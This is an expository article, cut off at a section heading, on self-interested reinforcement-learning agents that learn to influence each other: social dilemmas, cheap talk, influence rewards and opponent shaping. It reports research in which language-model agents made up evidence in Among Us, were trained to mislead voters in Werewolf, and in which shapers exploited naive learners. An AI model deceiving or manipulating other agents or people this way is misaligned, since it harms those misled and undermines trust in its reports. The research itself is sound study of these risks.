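# Self-interested AI agents that learn to influence each other: cooperation, manipulation and how to tell them apart

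## Self-interested agents, social dilemmas and the ways one agent can influence another

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents act in the same environment and affect one another's results. The agents may share a goal, or each may pursue its own. An agent is self-interested if its developers have trained or instructed it to maximise its own reward and have given it no built-in concern for the reward of others. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an everyday example. A self-driving car needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and another car would make room, but only if the first keeps moving and does not stay in the gap. Both cars would gain from this arrangement, but neither can impose it on the other.

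Each car therefore has a reason to influence the other. Influence here means a change in one agent's behaviour caused by another agent's actions or messages. The term is neutral and covers the effects of both honest signals and bluffs. The agent that exerts influence is the influencer, and the agent whose behaviour changes is the target. Researchers can now train agents to seek influence over each other, but they disagree about whether such training produces good partners or skilled manipulators.

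### Learning from reward

Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves through trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, often only a part of them, and chooses an action. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy, which in current systems is usually a neural network. The environment then returns a number, the reward. A run from start to reset is an episode, and after a batch of episodes the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with good results more likely. The agent maximises the sum of its future rewards, with later ones discounted. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. When several self-interested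 agents learn together, each has its own policy and maximises the sum of only its own rewards.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse when all act selfishly. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation first tried out on colleagues in 1950. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor offers each of two suspects freedom if he confesses and his accomplice stays silent. Both confess and fare worse than if both had stayed silent.

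Game theorists call staying silent "cooperation" and confessing "defection", and they use points instead of prison terms. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports that the values below are the most common in the literature.

| Points for player A | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| A defects | 5 | 1 |

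A does better by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 points instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

When the game is repeated, a player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, steady cooperation earns 30 points over ten rounds, while steady defection earns 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). If the game has no known last round and players give enough weight to future payoffs, cooperation is a best reply to tit-for-tat. But against a partner who always defects,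 defection is still best, earning 10 points over ten rounds where tit-for-tat earns 9. The repeated game therefore has a good equilibrium in which both players cooperate, a bad one in which both defect, and many others, and the theory does not predict which of them a pair of learners will reach.

### Why independent learners tend to defect

Self-interested agents usually reach the bad equilibrium. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the large number of equilibria and to the fact that each agent's environment keeps changing as the other agents learn. A naive learner treats the other agents as a fixed part of its environment and improves its play against their recent behavior.

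*Learned Collusion* (2023) describes how agents get trapped in mutual defection under Q-learning, a simple method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. If its partner mostly defects, an agent that occasionally tries cooperating gets the worst payoff in the table. Its estimate for cooperation falls and it goes back to defecting, so its partner learns to defect in the same way.

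The condition for escape has a neat form in Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. In their simplified game, cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*. Let *r* be the partner's reciprocity: the chance that the partner cooperates after a cooperative move, minus the chance that it does so after a defection. A learner that cooperates in a share *x* of the rounds pays *cx*. Its cooperation also raises the partner's rate of cooperation by *rx*, which is worth *brx*. The learner's average payoff is therefore

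$$\text{payoff} = \text{constant} + (br - c)\,x,$$

where the constant depends only on the partner. More cooperation pays if *r* is greater than *c/b*, and otherwise it loses. With *c/b* at one half, the usual setting in their simulations, a partner must be more than 50 percentage points likelier to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Few partners drawn at random are that responsive. Wolfe and Plotkin started 2,500 learners with random strategies and let each climb towards a higher payoff. Willingness to forgive a defection collapsed first, and when all the agents learned at the same speed the whole population ended in unconditional defection.

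Agents tend strongly toward that outcome, but they don't always reach it. When Wolfe and Plotkin gave the agents different learning rates and changed nothing else, the population settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. This happened because the slow learners were still reciprocating when the population had stopped forgiving. In *Learned Collusion*, the Q-learners leave the defection trap fairly often at some settings, though they can fall back into it. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners that remember one round can reach cooperation. Selfish learning can therefore produce cooperation, but whether it does depends on details such as memory and learning speed, which a designer may not control in other people's agents.

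### Two games with apples

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates by choosing one of two actions. In real situations, an agent must first work out how to cooperate, and researchers use small video games on a grid to get closer to this. Two of these games, Cleanup and Harvest, are used throughout the field. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes both in detail. In both games, five agents, each with a limited view of the map, earn 1 point for every apple they collect.

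Cleanup is about a public good, which a few agents must work to provide and all can use. Apples grow in a field, but waste builds up in the water supply and slows their growth until none appear. Every episode begins with the water just past that point, so someone has to leave the field and clean the water before any apples can grow. Agents who stay in the field earn more than those who clean, but if they all stay, nobody earns anything.

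In Harvest, agents pick apples from a shared supply. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group does better over the 1,000 steps of an episode if its members hold back. In both games, an agent can also fire a beam that penalizes another agent. In the version Jaques and colleagues used, an agent loses 1 point for firing, and the target loses 50 if hit.

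Hughes and colleagues checked that these games really are social dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate and others to free-ride, then comparing their payoffs. Ordinary selfish learners failed to find good outcomes for the group in either game. The usual measure of success is the total reward of all five agents, which can be high even when it is divided very unequally. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents directly on the group's reward in Cleanup, and among the solutions that scored more than 20 points in total, they found none in which every agent earned something.

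### Cheap talk

Agents that could talk might arrange who cleans and who picks, but their messages would be what economists call cheap talk, which is free to send, binds nobody and may be false. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything if sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, but messages carry no information if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

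Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied communication between two sides whose interests partly align. In their model, a sender knows a number that the receiver does not, and the receiver acts on the sender's message. They proved that in equilibrium the sender reveals only a range containing the number, and that messages can carry more information when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

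A small example shows why. The hidden number is between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the number, the sender wants an action 10 higher, and each side's loss is the square of the action's distance from its own ideal. Exact reports cannot work, because if the receiver believed them, the sender would add 10. Two coarse messages can work, with "low" meaning below 30 and "high" meaning above 30. The receiver then answers with 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A sender who sees exactly 30 would like 40, which is 25 away from both answers, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Below 30 it prefers to send "low", and above 30 it prefers "high". If the gap in preferences shrinks to 5, three ranges become possible. If the gap is 25 or more, no message gives the receiver useful information.

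The theorem describes how much information can pass between players who already understand each other's signals. Learners that start with meaningless symbols must first give them a meaning, and early experiments suggested that selfish learners fail to do this. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), pairs of agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent was given only its own value for each item, and both got nothing if they failed to agree in time. The agents had one channel for proposals, which bound the proposer if the other agent accepted, and another for non-binding strings of arbitrary symbols.

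In a negotiation game studied by Cao and colleagues, self-interested agents learned to bargain by exchanging proposals. When they could exchange only arbitrary symbols, they reached 75 per cent of the highest possible joint reward, against 77 per cent with no communication, and their messages consisted mostly of one repeated symbol. Agents rewarded for the sum of both payoffs reached 99 per cent with the same symbols. Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. They also suspected that the result was partly due to the set-up, since their agents had no memory of earlier games and so could not punish a liar. Jaques and colleagues later saw much the same failure to communicate in the games Cleanup and Harvest when they trained the message channel on ordinary game reward alone.

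Later work has superseded this result. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) reports that agents with partly opposed interests do learn to communicate under standard training, and that they communicate more when their interests overlap more, roughly as Sobel and Crawford's theory predicts. Agents built on large language models already share a language, so they don't have to invent one. In the negotiation game of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), cheap talk raised the joint efficiency of pairs of models from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent under competitive conditions. Because that figure measures the pair's combined result, it doesn't show whether one model talked the other into a worse share, which is a serious possibility once agents can communicate effectively.

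### Four routes of influence

Talk is only one way for agents to influence each other. An agent can change what another agent does now, what it believes, the payoffs of its options, or what it learns over time.

The most direct way for one agent to influence another is physical. Jaques and colleagues built a small test world in which one agent is trapped in a box that another agent can open. Opening the box immediately changes what the trapped agent does.

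An agent can change another agent's beliefs through its actions alone. In one Cleanup run, an agent moved only when it was going after an apple. A neighbour that could not see the apples could infer from this movement that one had appeared, and it changed its plans accordingly.

The fining beam changes an agent's rewards. If an agent is fined 50 points whenever it picks apples while the water is dirty, cleaning becomes the better choice, whatever the agent believes about the state of the field.

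Influence on learning is slower and may outlast the encounter. For example, tit-for-tat's reciprocity is above Wolfe and Plotkin's threshold of *c/b*, so when a player sticks to it against a naive learner, each update pushes the learner's policy towards cooperation.

A single act can influence another agent by several of these routes. A fine, for example, can both deter and teach. Influence by any of these routes can be benign or harmful. The agent whose movements reveal where apples are could lure a rival away from a full patch by heading towards an empty one. An agent can use the beam to enforce a fair cleaning rota or to keep a weaker agent out of the field.

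There are three views of what happens when training rewards agents for using these means of influence. Jaques and colleagues argue that an influence reward, meaning extra training reward for changing what others do, leads agents to send useful information, because a listener is free to ignore anything else. Meulemans and colleagues find that self-interested agents can end up cooperating if they are capable of opponent shaping, which is acting to steer what another agent learns. The third, more pessimistic view is that an agent that gets better at influence also gets better at exploitation. It builds on a warning from Dafoe and colleagues that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones. The disagreement is about where coordination stops and manipulation starts, whether the freedom to ignore a message protects the target, whether exploitation lasts once the other side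 can respond, whether agents learn to exploit others without being instructed to, and whether an observer could tell.

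## The view that rewarding influence makes agents useful to each other

Jaques and colleagues wanted selfish learners to cooperate in Cleanup and Harvest without having to see one another's rewards. Hughes and colleagues had earlier built inequity-averse agents, which lose reward when their own rewards differ too much from the group's, so they have to know everyone else's. An agent rarely knows the rewards of strangers, but it can often see what they do. Jaques and colleagues therefore gave agents a bonus for changing what other agents do, and let them learn how through training. They claim that agents trained to earn this bonus through messages will end up giving each other useful information, even though the bonus doesn't specifically reward helping.

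### The influence reward

At each step an influencer receives

$$r = \alpha e + \beta c,$$

where *e* is its reward from the game, *c* is its influence score, and the weights α and β set how much each one counts.

The influence score answers a counterfactual question: how would the other agent have acted if I had done something else in this situation? Suppose influencer *k* has just taken the action $a^k$, and target *j* is about to choose its own action $a^j$ in situation *s*. The target's policy gives a probability for each action it might take. With $a^k$ as it really was, these probabilities are the target's conditional policy. The training program then replaces $a^k$ with the other actions *k* could have taken, works out the target's probabilities for each, and averages the results, weighting each action by how likely *k* was to take it. The average is the target's marginal policy, which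 describes how *j* would behave if it took no account of *k*. The score is the gap between the two policies, added up over all targets:

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s)\;\big\|\;p(a^j \mid s)\,\big].$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities *p* is from another set *q*:

$$D_{KL}[\,p\,\|\,q\,] = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

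It is zero when the two sets are identical. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

### An example with two routes

A target has to choose between routes A and B. Each is the faster one half of the time, and only the influencer can see which. The influencer sends message 1 or message 2, each half of the time. After message 1 the target takes route A with probability 0.9, and after message 2 with probability 0.3. Its marginal probability of taking A is therefore 0.6, and the two messages score

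$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.226, \qquad 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.6} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} = 0.184.$$

Both messages shift the probability by 0.3, but message 1 scores higher because it brings the target closer to certainty. The two scores average 0.205 nats.

Suppose the influencer is truthful and sends message 1 when A is faster and message 2 when B is. The target picks the faster route 90 per cent of the time when it is A and 70 per cent when it is B, or 80 per cent overall. If the influencer swaps the two messages, the target is right only 20 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it chose at random.

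| | Average influence score | Target takes the faster route |
|---|---|---|
| Target follows true messages | 0.205 | 80% |
| Target follows reversed messages | 0.205 | 20% |
| Target ignores the messages | 0 | 50% |

The influencer gets the same bonus for helping the target as for misleading it, because the formula doesn't include the target's reward. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise describes the bonus as rewarding an agent for affecting others "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets". If the bonus makes agents useful to each other, the reason must lie outside the formula.

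Jaques and colleagues prove that the average score equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, or how much one agent's action reveals about the other's. With two equally likely messages, the score can't exceed ln 2 (0.693 nats), which the influencer would reach if the target obeyed every time. An influencer that always sends the same message scores zero, because the target's conditional and marginal policies are then identical. The selfish negotiators in Cao and colleagues' study mostly repeated one symbol, so this bonus would have given them a reason to vary their messages.

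Jaques and colleagues expected that agents with high mutual information would be well coordinated. *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization* (Cuervo and Alzate, 2020) supports this. Agents in a social dilemma cooperated more when mutual information between their actions was added to the training objective. But two agents that always meet at the worse of two meeting places also have closely linked actions. In a small test problem in *PMIC* (2022), methods that strengthened the link indiscriminately were more likely to settle on an inferior joint behaviour than a method that could also break it. This happened because each increase in correlation made other arrangements harder to learn.

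### Three experiments

Jaques and colleagues tested the bonus in Cleanup and Harvest. For each kind of agent, they searched at random for good training settings, then reported results for the best setting across five training runs with different random seeds. The baseline agents were ordinary selfish learners that used the same algorithm, A3C, without the bonus.

In the first experiment, agents influenced each other through their actions. Influencers moved first at each step, and their targets could take those moves into account even when the influencer was out of view. To test whether this information helped by itself, Jaques and colleagues also trained a group that could see everyone's actions but received no bonus for influence. Seeing the actions helped somewhat, and adding the bonus raised the total reward significantly further in both games. In Harvest, the agents learned little without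 the bonus.

The best Cleanup setting had a single influencer. One such influencer was the agent, described earlier, whose movements revealed to a neighbour that an apple had appeared. It stood still the rest of the time, while the others wandered about, so an agent that had been cleaning the river could infer from its stillness that no apples had grown yet. Nobody designed this code, but it makes sense under the formula, because an agent that wanders at random gives others no reason to react to its movements.

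In the small test world with an agent trapped in a box, the influencer opened the box in 88 per cent of runs, while an ordinary selfish agent never did once its training had settled. The bonus can therefore produce a helpful act, but in this world helping was also the obvious way to have an effect, and the influencer gave up little by doing it because the apples outside never ran out. Locking a free agent in could presumably also have earned a bonus.

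The second experiment gave agents a message channel. Every agent sent one arbitrary symbol per step, and all the others received it at the next step. Each agent's network had separate outputs for actions and messages. Jaques and colleagues trained the action output only on game reward and the message output on the combined reward *r*. In the comparison group, they trained both outputs on game reward alone. In both games, the agents with the influence bonus learned faster and collected significantly more reward for most of training.

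In Cleanup, the best setting for messages had α, the weight on the game reward, at zero, so the senders' messages were trained only on influence. Senders earned no more for influence that benefited them in the game than for any other influence, so the Cleanup result provides little evidence about senders who gain by misleading. In Harvest, the best setting had α at 1 and β, the weight on influence, at 4.8, so senders did have a stake in how they influenced their listeners, though the influence score had the larger weight.

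In the third experiment, agents estimated their influence without access to each other's networks. The first experiment had computed the influence score using the target's network, which a developer cannot do with a stranger's agent. Jaques and colleagues therefore gave each agent a second network that learned, from watching the others, to predict their next actions. The agent could then estimate its influence by using this network to predict what the others would have done if it had acted differently. Because the predictions were less accurate for agents out of sight, an agent earned the bonus only for influencing agents it could see. A comparison group with the same prediction network but no bonus collected less.

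The table gives the total reward of the group at the end of training.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selfish learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse agents (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the bonus beat ordinary selfish learning in both games. The learned-model version beat the inequity-averse agents only in Cleanup, and the other two versions beat them only in Harvest.

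Total reward can also mislead. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to pick apples, and the group scored very well because four pickers are less likely than five to strip the field. Jaques and colleagues discarded these runs. They also multiplied each total by a measure of how equally the agents shared it, and the agents with the bonus still scored higher. This is decent evidence, at least in these two games, that the higher totals didn't come from a few agents gaining at the others' expense.

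### The freedom to ignore

Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent may be able to influence another uncooperatively through its actions, but they argue that influence through messages does not have this problem. The target does not have to act on a message, so it can ignore one that contains nothing of value. Its actions are also trained only on its own game reward, so it will learn to change its behaviour in response to a message only if the message helps it get more of that reward. They conclude that influential messages must contain information that is useful to the target.

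The two routes show how this is supposed to work. Let *q* be the share of messages that name the faster route, and let *x* be the share of the time that the target takes the route named. The target is then right at a rate of

$$qx + (1-q)(1-x) = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,x.$$

If most messages are true, *q* is above one half, and the target gains by following them more often. If the influencer reverses every message, *q* is zero, and each update makes the target follow them less often. When *x* falls to one half, the target ignores the messages and the influencer's bonus disappears. If training continues, the target learns to do the opposite of what it hears, so it can rely on the messages even though they are always false.

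So the protection comes from the target's learning, not from the influence formula. "Useful" here means only that listening to the sender earns the target more reward than ignoring it, on average, over the situations in which the target trained. Direct tests are needed to show whether that is enough to protect a target from a sender with its own interests.

The argument covers only the second of the three experiments. In the first, agents influenced others through their actions, and in the best Cleanup setting Jaques and colleagues also gave the targets a bonus for being influenced. In the third, each agent's actions were trained on influence as well as game reward, so the argument's condition that a target learns only from its own game reward did not hold. The highest scores in the table, 392 in Cleanup and 1,073 in Harvest, come from experiments the argument doesn't cover.

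### Did the listeners benefit?

Jaques and colleagues looked for signs that the messages in the second experiment carried meaning. Senders with the bonus were more consistent than those without it in sending the same symbol whenever they took the same action. In the comparison group, one agent's symbol had almost no link to another's next action.

Among the agents with the bonus, this link was strong only at moments of high influence. An agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of timesteps. Jaques and colleagues interpret this as selective listening, where the target ignores most messages and reacts when one matters to it. The pattern fits their argument well, but a listener that was only rarely fooled would produce the same pattern. Their measure of coordination also uses only the best-coordinated pair in each group, so it does not show how many agents understood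 the code.

Jaques and colleagues found more direct evidence by comparing influence with reward in a sample of 100 training conditions, which differed in their settings and random seeds. The agents most influenced by messages also tended to receive more reward themselves, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. If these are ordinary linear correlations, influence is associated with about 45 per cent of the variation in reward in Cleanup and 12 per cent in Harvest.

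This positive correlation counts against the idea that influence usually harmed the listener, since the correlation would then probably be negative. But it can't show that the messages caused the higher rewards. Some settings make agents learn better in general, and an agent that learns well will probably be better both at using messages and at collecting apples. A minority of listeners could also have earned less because they listened. A stronger test would scramble the messages that reach a trained listener and measure how much reward it loses.

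The agents that Jaques and colleagues studied met repeatedly, so a sender that lied would lose its influence as listeners learned to disregard it. In a one-shot encounter, a liar has no future influence to lose, and Jaques and colleagues don't guarantee that its messages would be useful. They also caution that whether influence through actions leads to cooperation may depend on the task and on the balance between α and β.

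### Replications and revised rewards

Few independent studies have checked the original result. In *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) trained several types of agents in Cleanup and Harvest with and without intrinsic rewards, which are bonuses added to the reward from the game. These bonuses combined curiosity with empowerment, the family of rewards that includes the influence reward, and Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that they changed the outcome. This is weak evidence against Jaques and colleagues, because Heemskerk used a different algorithm, PPO, without tuning its settings, and PPO failed in Harvest altogether. The public code for the two games doesn't settle the matter either, because the published results come from untuned PPO and A3C, the algorithm Jaques and colleagues used, "remains untested", according to the notes in timf34's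 copy of the code, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*.

Eccles and colleagues (2019) gave listeners an incentive to respond to messages, but found no improvement when they measured the response over a single step. They then used a measure that covers several steps. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) reports this result and uses measures of listening to detect private conventions between agents. The result doesn't contradict the original experiments, which gave the bonus to the sender, but it suggests that one-step influence is a fragile training signal.

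*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) still repeats the original finding, listing a preference for influencing others among the motivations that have led to cooperation in Cleanup. It also lists a preference for a certain ratio between one's own reward and others' rewards, which builds concern for others directly into the agent.

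Researchers who use influence rewards today often modify them to make the influence beneficial. In *PIMAEX* (2025), the bonus comes from the influenced agent, and only for influence that led it to discover something new. This gives the influenced agent some control over the reward, which it lacks under the original formula.

*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) ties influence to team performance, because raw influence "need not be task-beneficial". Its agents play Overcooked, a cooking game in which all players share one reward. An agent earns a bonus when what it does makes a teammate more likely to soon take the action that would most change the state of the kitchen. A window of several steps allows for delayed reactions. In a later stage of training, agents earn a further bonus for moving the team's play towards patterns that scored well in the past.

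In a layout where ingredients must pass along a chain, this system beat a strong rival method by about 17 per cent in teams of two and of three. In a layout where reward was easy to find, agents that had trained with copies of themselves did slightly better (801 against 776 points). Sheng and Paleja also tested the system with 30 people, and it did significantly better than both rival methods in two of the six combinations of layout and team size. These comparisons test the whole system, so they don't isolate the contribution of influence. The teammates also share one reward, so they have no motive to exploit each other.

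### Rewarding language models for influence

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models, which are closer to the agents that companies now deploy. The models learn to play a version of Among Us, in which four crewmates try to identify the one impostor who is killing them. After each message, the program prompts every living crewmate to say whom it would vote out. The speaker's reward is the rise in the total probability that the crewmates give to the true impostor. If one message raises that probability from 20 to 50 per cent for each of three crewmates, the speaker earns 0.9.

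Unlike the original formula, this one rewards influence only when it moves listeners towards the truth. Crewmates trained with it won twice as often as crewmates trained only on the game's own rewards. Most of that gain came from teaching them to listen by having them predict the impostor from the discussion, and the speaking reward added relatively little.

Sarkar and colleagues also found that the trained crewmates often made up evidence and said whatever would best convince the others to vote out the real impostor. A false report of a sighting can lead a listener to the right verdict, so a message can be useful in the sense that Jaques and colleagues had in mind and still be dishonest, even when speaker and listener are on the same side.

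To train the impostors, Sarkar and colleagues reversed the sign of the same influence measure, so that an impostor was rewarded for moving crewmates away from the truth. The impostors learned to imitate the way crewmates talked and to accuse others in return, and the crewmates sometimes believed them. The crewmates still won between 51 and 56 per cent of games after several rounds in which each side trained against the other.

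Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, rewarded influence that was meant to harm its targets. In One Night Werewolf, players vote on which of them is the Werewolf. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to play the Minion, who knows the Werewolf's identity and wins if the Werewolf escapes. The Minion picked an innocent player and earned reward when the others voted for that player and not for the Werewolf.

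All five trained models got better at this, though by very different amounts. The share of votes that landed on the chosen victim rose by 28.7 per cent for DeepSeek-7B, 11.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and only 2.1 per cent for Qwen3-4B. For DeepSeek-7B, the Werewolf side's win rate rose by 48 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B improved in all four runs, by between 7 and 26.3 per cent.

In a second game, Avalon, Zhang and colleagues used a comparison much like the counterfactual one of Jaques and colleagues. The other players voted on a proposed team once before seeing the trained model's message and once after, and the model earned reward for achieving its target outcome and for shifting votes towards it. The gains were steadier than in the first game, ranging from 10.6 to 21.3 per cent across the five models.

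The Werewolf result doesn't refute the argument about the freedom to ignore, because that argument also requires listeners who can learn from having believed a speaker. The voters could disregard what the Minion said, but they were ready-made language models that did not learn during the Minion's training.

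## The view that agents which shape each other's learning end up cooperating

When the target is itself learning, unlike the voters in the Werewolf experiment, an influencer's current actions also affect how the target will behave after its next few updates. Opponent shaping means taking this effect into account when choosing actions, and an agent that does so is called a shaper. A shaper needs no influence reward. It maximises its own game reward, including what it will collect after the other agent has changed.

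"Opponent" is the usual term for the other player, who may be a potential partner. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) describes opponent shaping as manipulation of a co-player's learning, though whether it is manipulation in the disapproving sense depends on the test one applies. Advocates of shaping claim that if selfish agents of comparable ability each try to influence the other's learning to their own advantage, the pressure they put on each other will lead them to cooperate without being programmed to be kind.

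### Looking one learning step ahead

The first method of this kind came from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, and researchers know it as LOLA. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the adjustable parameters of two agents' policies, and let $V^1$ and $V^2$ be the total discounted reward each agent can expect. A naive learner changes its parameters by

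$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2),$$

where the gradient $\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1$ is the direction in which its own reward rises fastest and $\delta$ is the size of the step. It takes $\theta^2$ as given.

A LOLA agent assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner about to take a step of its own, $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$. It therefore maximises $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$, its reward after agent 2 has learned. Agent 2's step depends on $\theta^1$, because what pays for agent 2 depends on how agent 1 plays. For small steps, this gives the update

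$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 \;+\; \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2 .$$

The part before the plus sign is the naive update. In the part after it, $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ measures how much agent 1 would gain from each change in agent 2's policy, and $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter agent 2's next learning step. Their product favours changes to agent 1's policy that steer agent 2's learning in directions that benefit agent 1.

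The simplified game of Wolfe and Plotkin, in which cooperation costs a player *c* and gives the other player *b*, shows the effect in miniature. Suppose agent 2 cooperates in a share *x* of the rounds and agent 1 answers with reciprocity *r*. Reciprocity costs agent 1 *cx*, so a naive learner reduces it. But each unit of reciprocity also makes cooperation more profitable for agent 2, by *b*, and each unit of extra cooperation from agent 2 is worth *b* − *cr* to agent 1. The total LOLA push on *r* is therefore proportional to

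$$-cx + \eta\, b\,(b - cr).$$

With *c* = 1, *b* = 2, and *x* and *r* both at one half, this is −0.5 + 3η. The LOLA agent becomes more reciprocal if η is above one sixth, and otherwise drifts towards defection like a naive learner. It returns favours only because it expects the other agent to learn from them fast enough to make returning them worthwhile.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, which is almost pure defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and 81 per cent of them played tit-for-tat. These agents could compute gradients exactly, but when they had to estimate them from sampled games, the average fell to −1.17 and the share playing tit-for-tat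 to 66 per cent.

LOLA also increased cooperation in the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coloured coins on a small grid. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but this fell to about 60 per cent when they had to infer the other agent's policy from its behaviour.

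When a LOLA agent played a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, which was still better than the −1.99 it would have averaged against another naive learner. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 each, so each player in this comparison had a selfish reason to adopt LOLA whichever method the other used. Foerster and colleagues also tested a second-order version that anticipates the other agent's LOLA step. It gained nothing against ordinary LOLA, but they left open whether a different kind of method could exploit LOLA agents.

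LOLA is inconsistent because each agent treats the other as a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent assumes it can shape the other without adapting itself. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) similarly traces LOLA's failures to agents that act expecting the other to comply.

In the game of Chicken, this can be disastrous. Two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 point at the other's expense. If both go straight, each loses 100. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) found that LOLA agents tend to go straight to force the other driver to swerve. This works against most learners, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 against each other.

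### Treating many learning steps as one long game

Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, makes no assumption about how the other agent learns. It treats the whole course of the other agent's learning as one long game, in which each move is the shaper's choice of a policy for an entire episode. After each episode, the other agent updates and the shaper chooses its next policy. This continues for 100 episodes, and the shaper's score is its total reward over all of them. The shaper learns to play the long game by trial and error, using ordinary reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm, so it can learn to accept early losses for gains many updates later.

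The table gives average payoffs per round in the same prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is worth −1 and mutual defection −2.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

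The naive learner does worse against M-FOS than if it had defected in every round, which would have guaranteed it at least −2. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner becomes cooperative. It then alternates between plain defection and a policy that rewards cooperation on terms that are bad for the learner, whose small updates always come too late.

The result against LOLA shows that a more far-sighted shaper can exploit a short-sighted one, which Foerster and colleagues had left as an open question. But this depended on how Lu and colleagues trained the shaper. They tried two training methods and reported the better one, a genetic algorithm, which produced the exploitation. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, M-FOS and LOLA settled at −1.03 and −1.02, which is close to mutual cooperation.

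Two M-FOS agents cooperate almost perfectly, but Lu and colleagues trained them on a special schedule. Each agent at first faced only naive learners, which another M-FOS agent gradually replaced during training. Lu and colleagues introduced the schedule because independent learning in such games is unstable and depends heavily on where the agents start. Later work explains why early practice against naive learners matters so much.

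### Advantage Alignment

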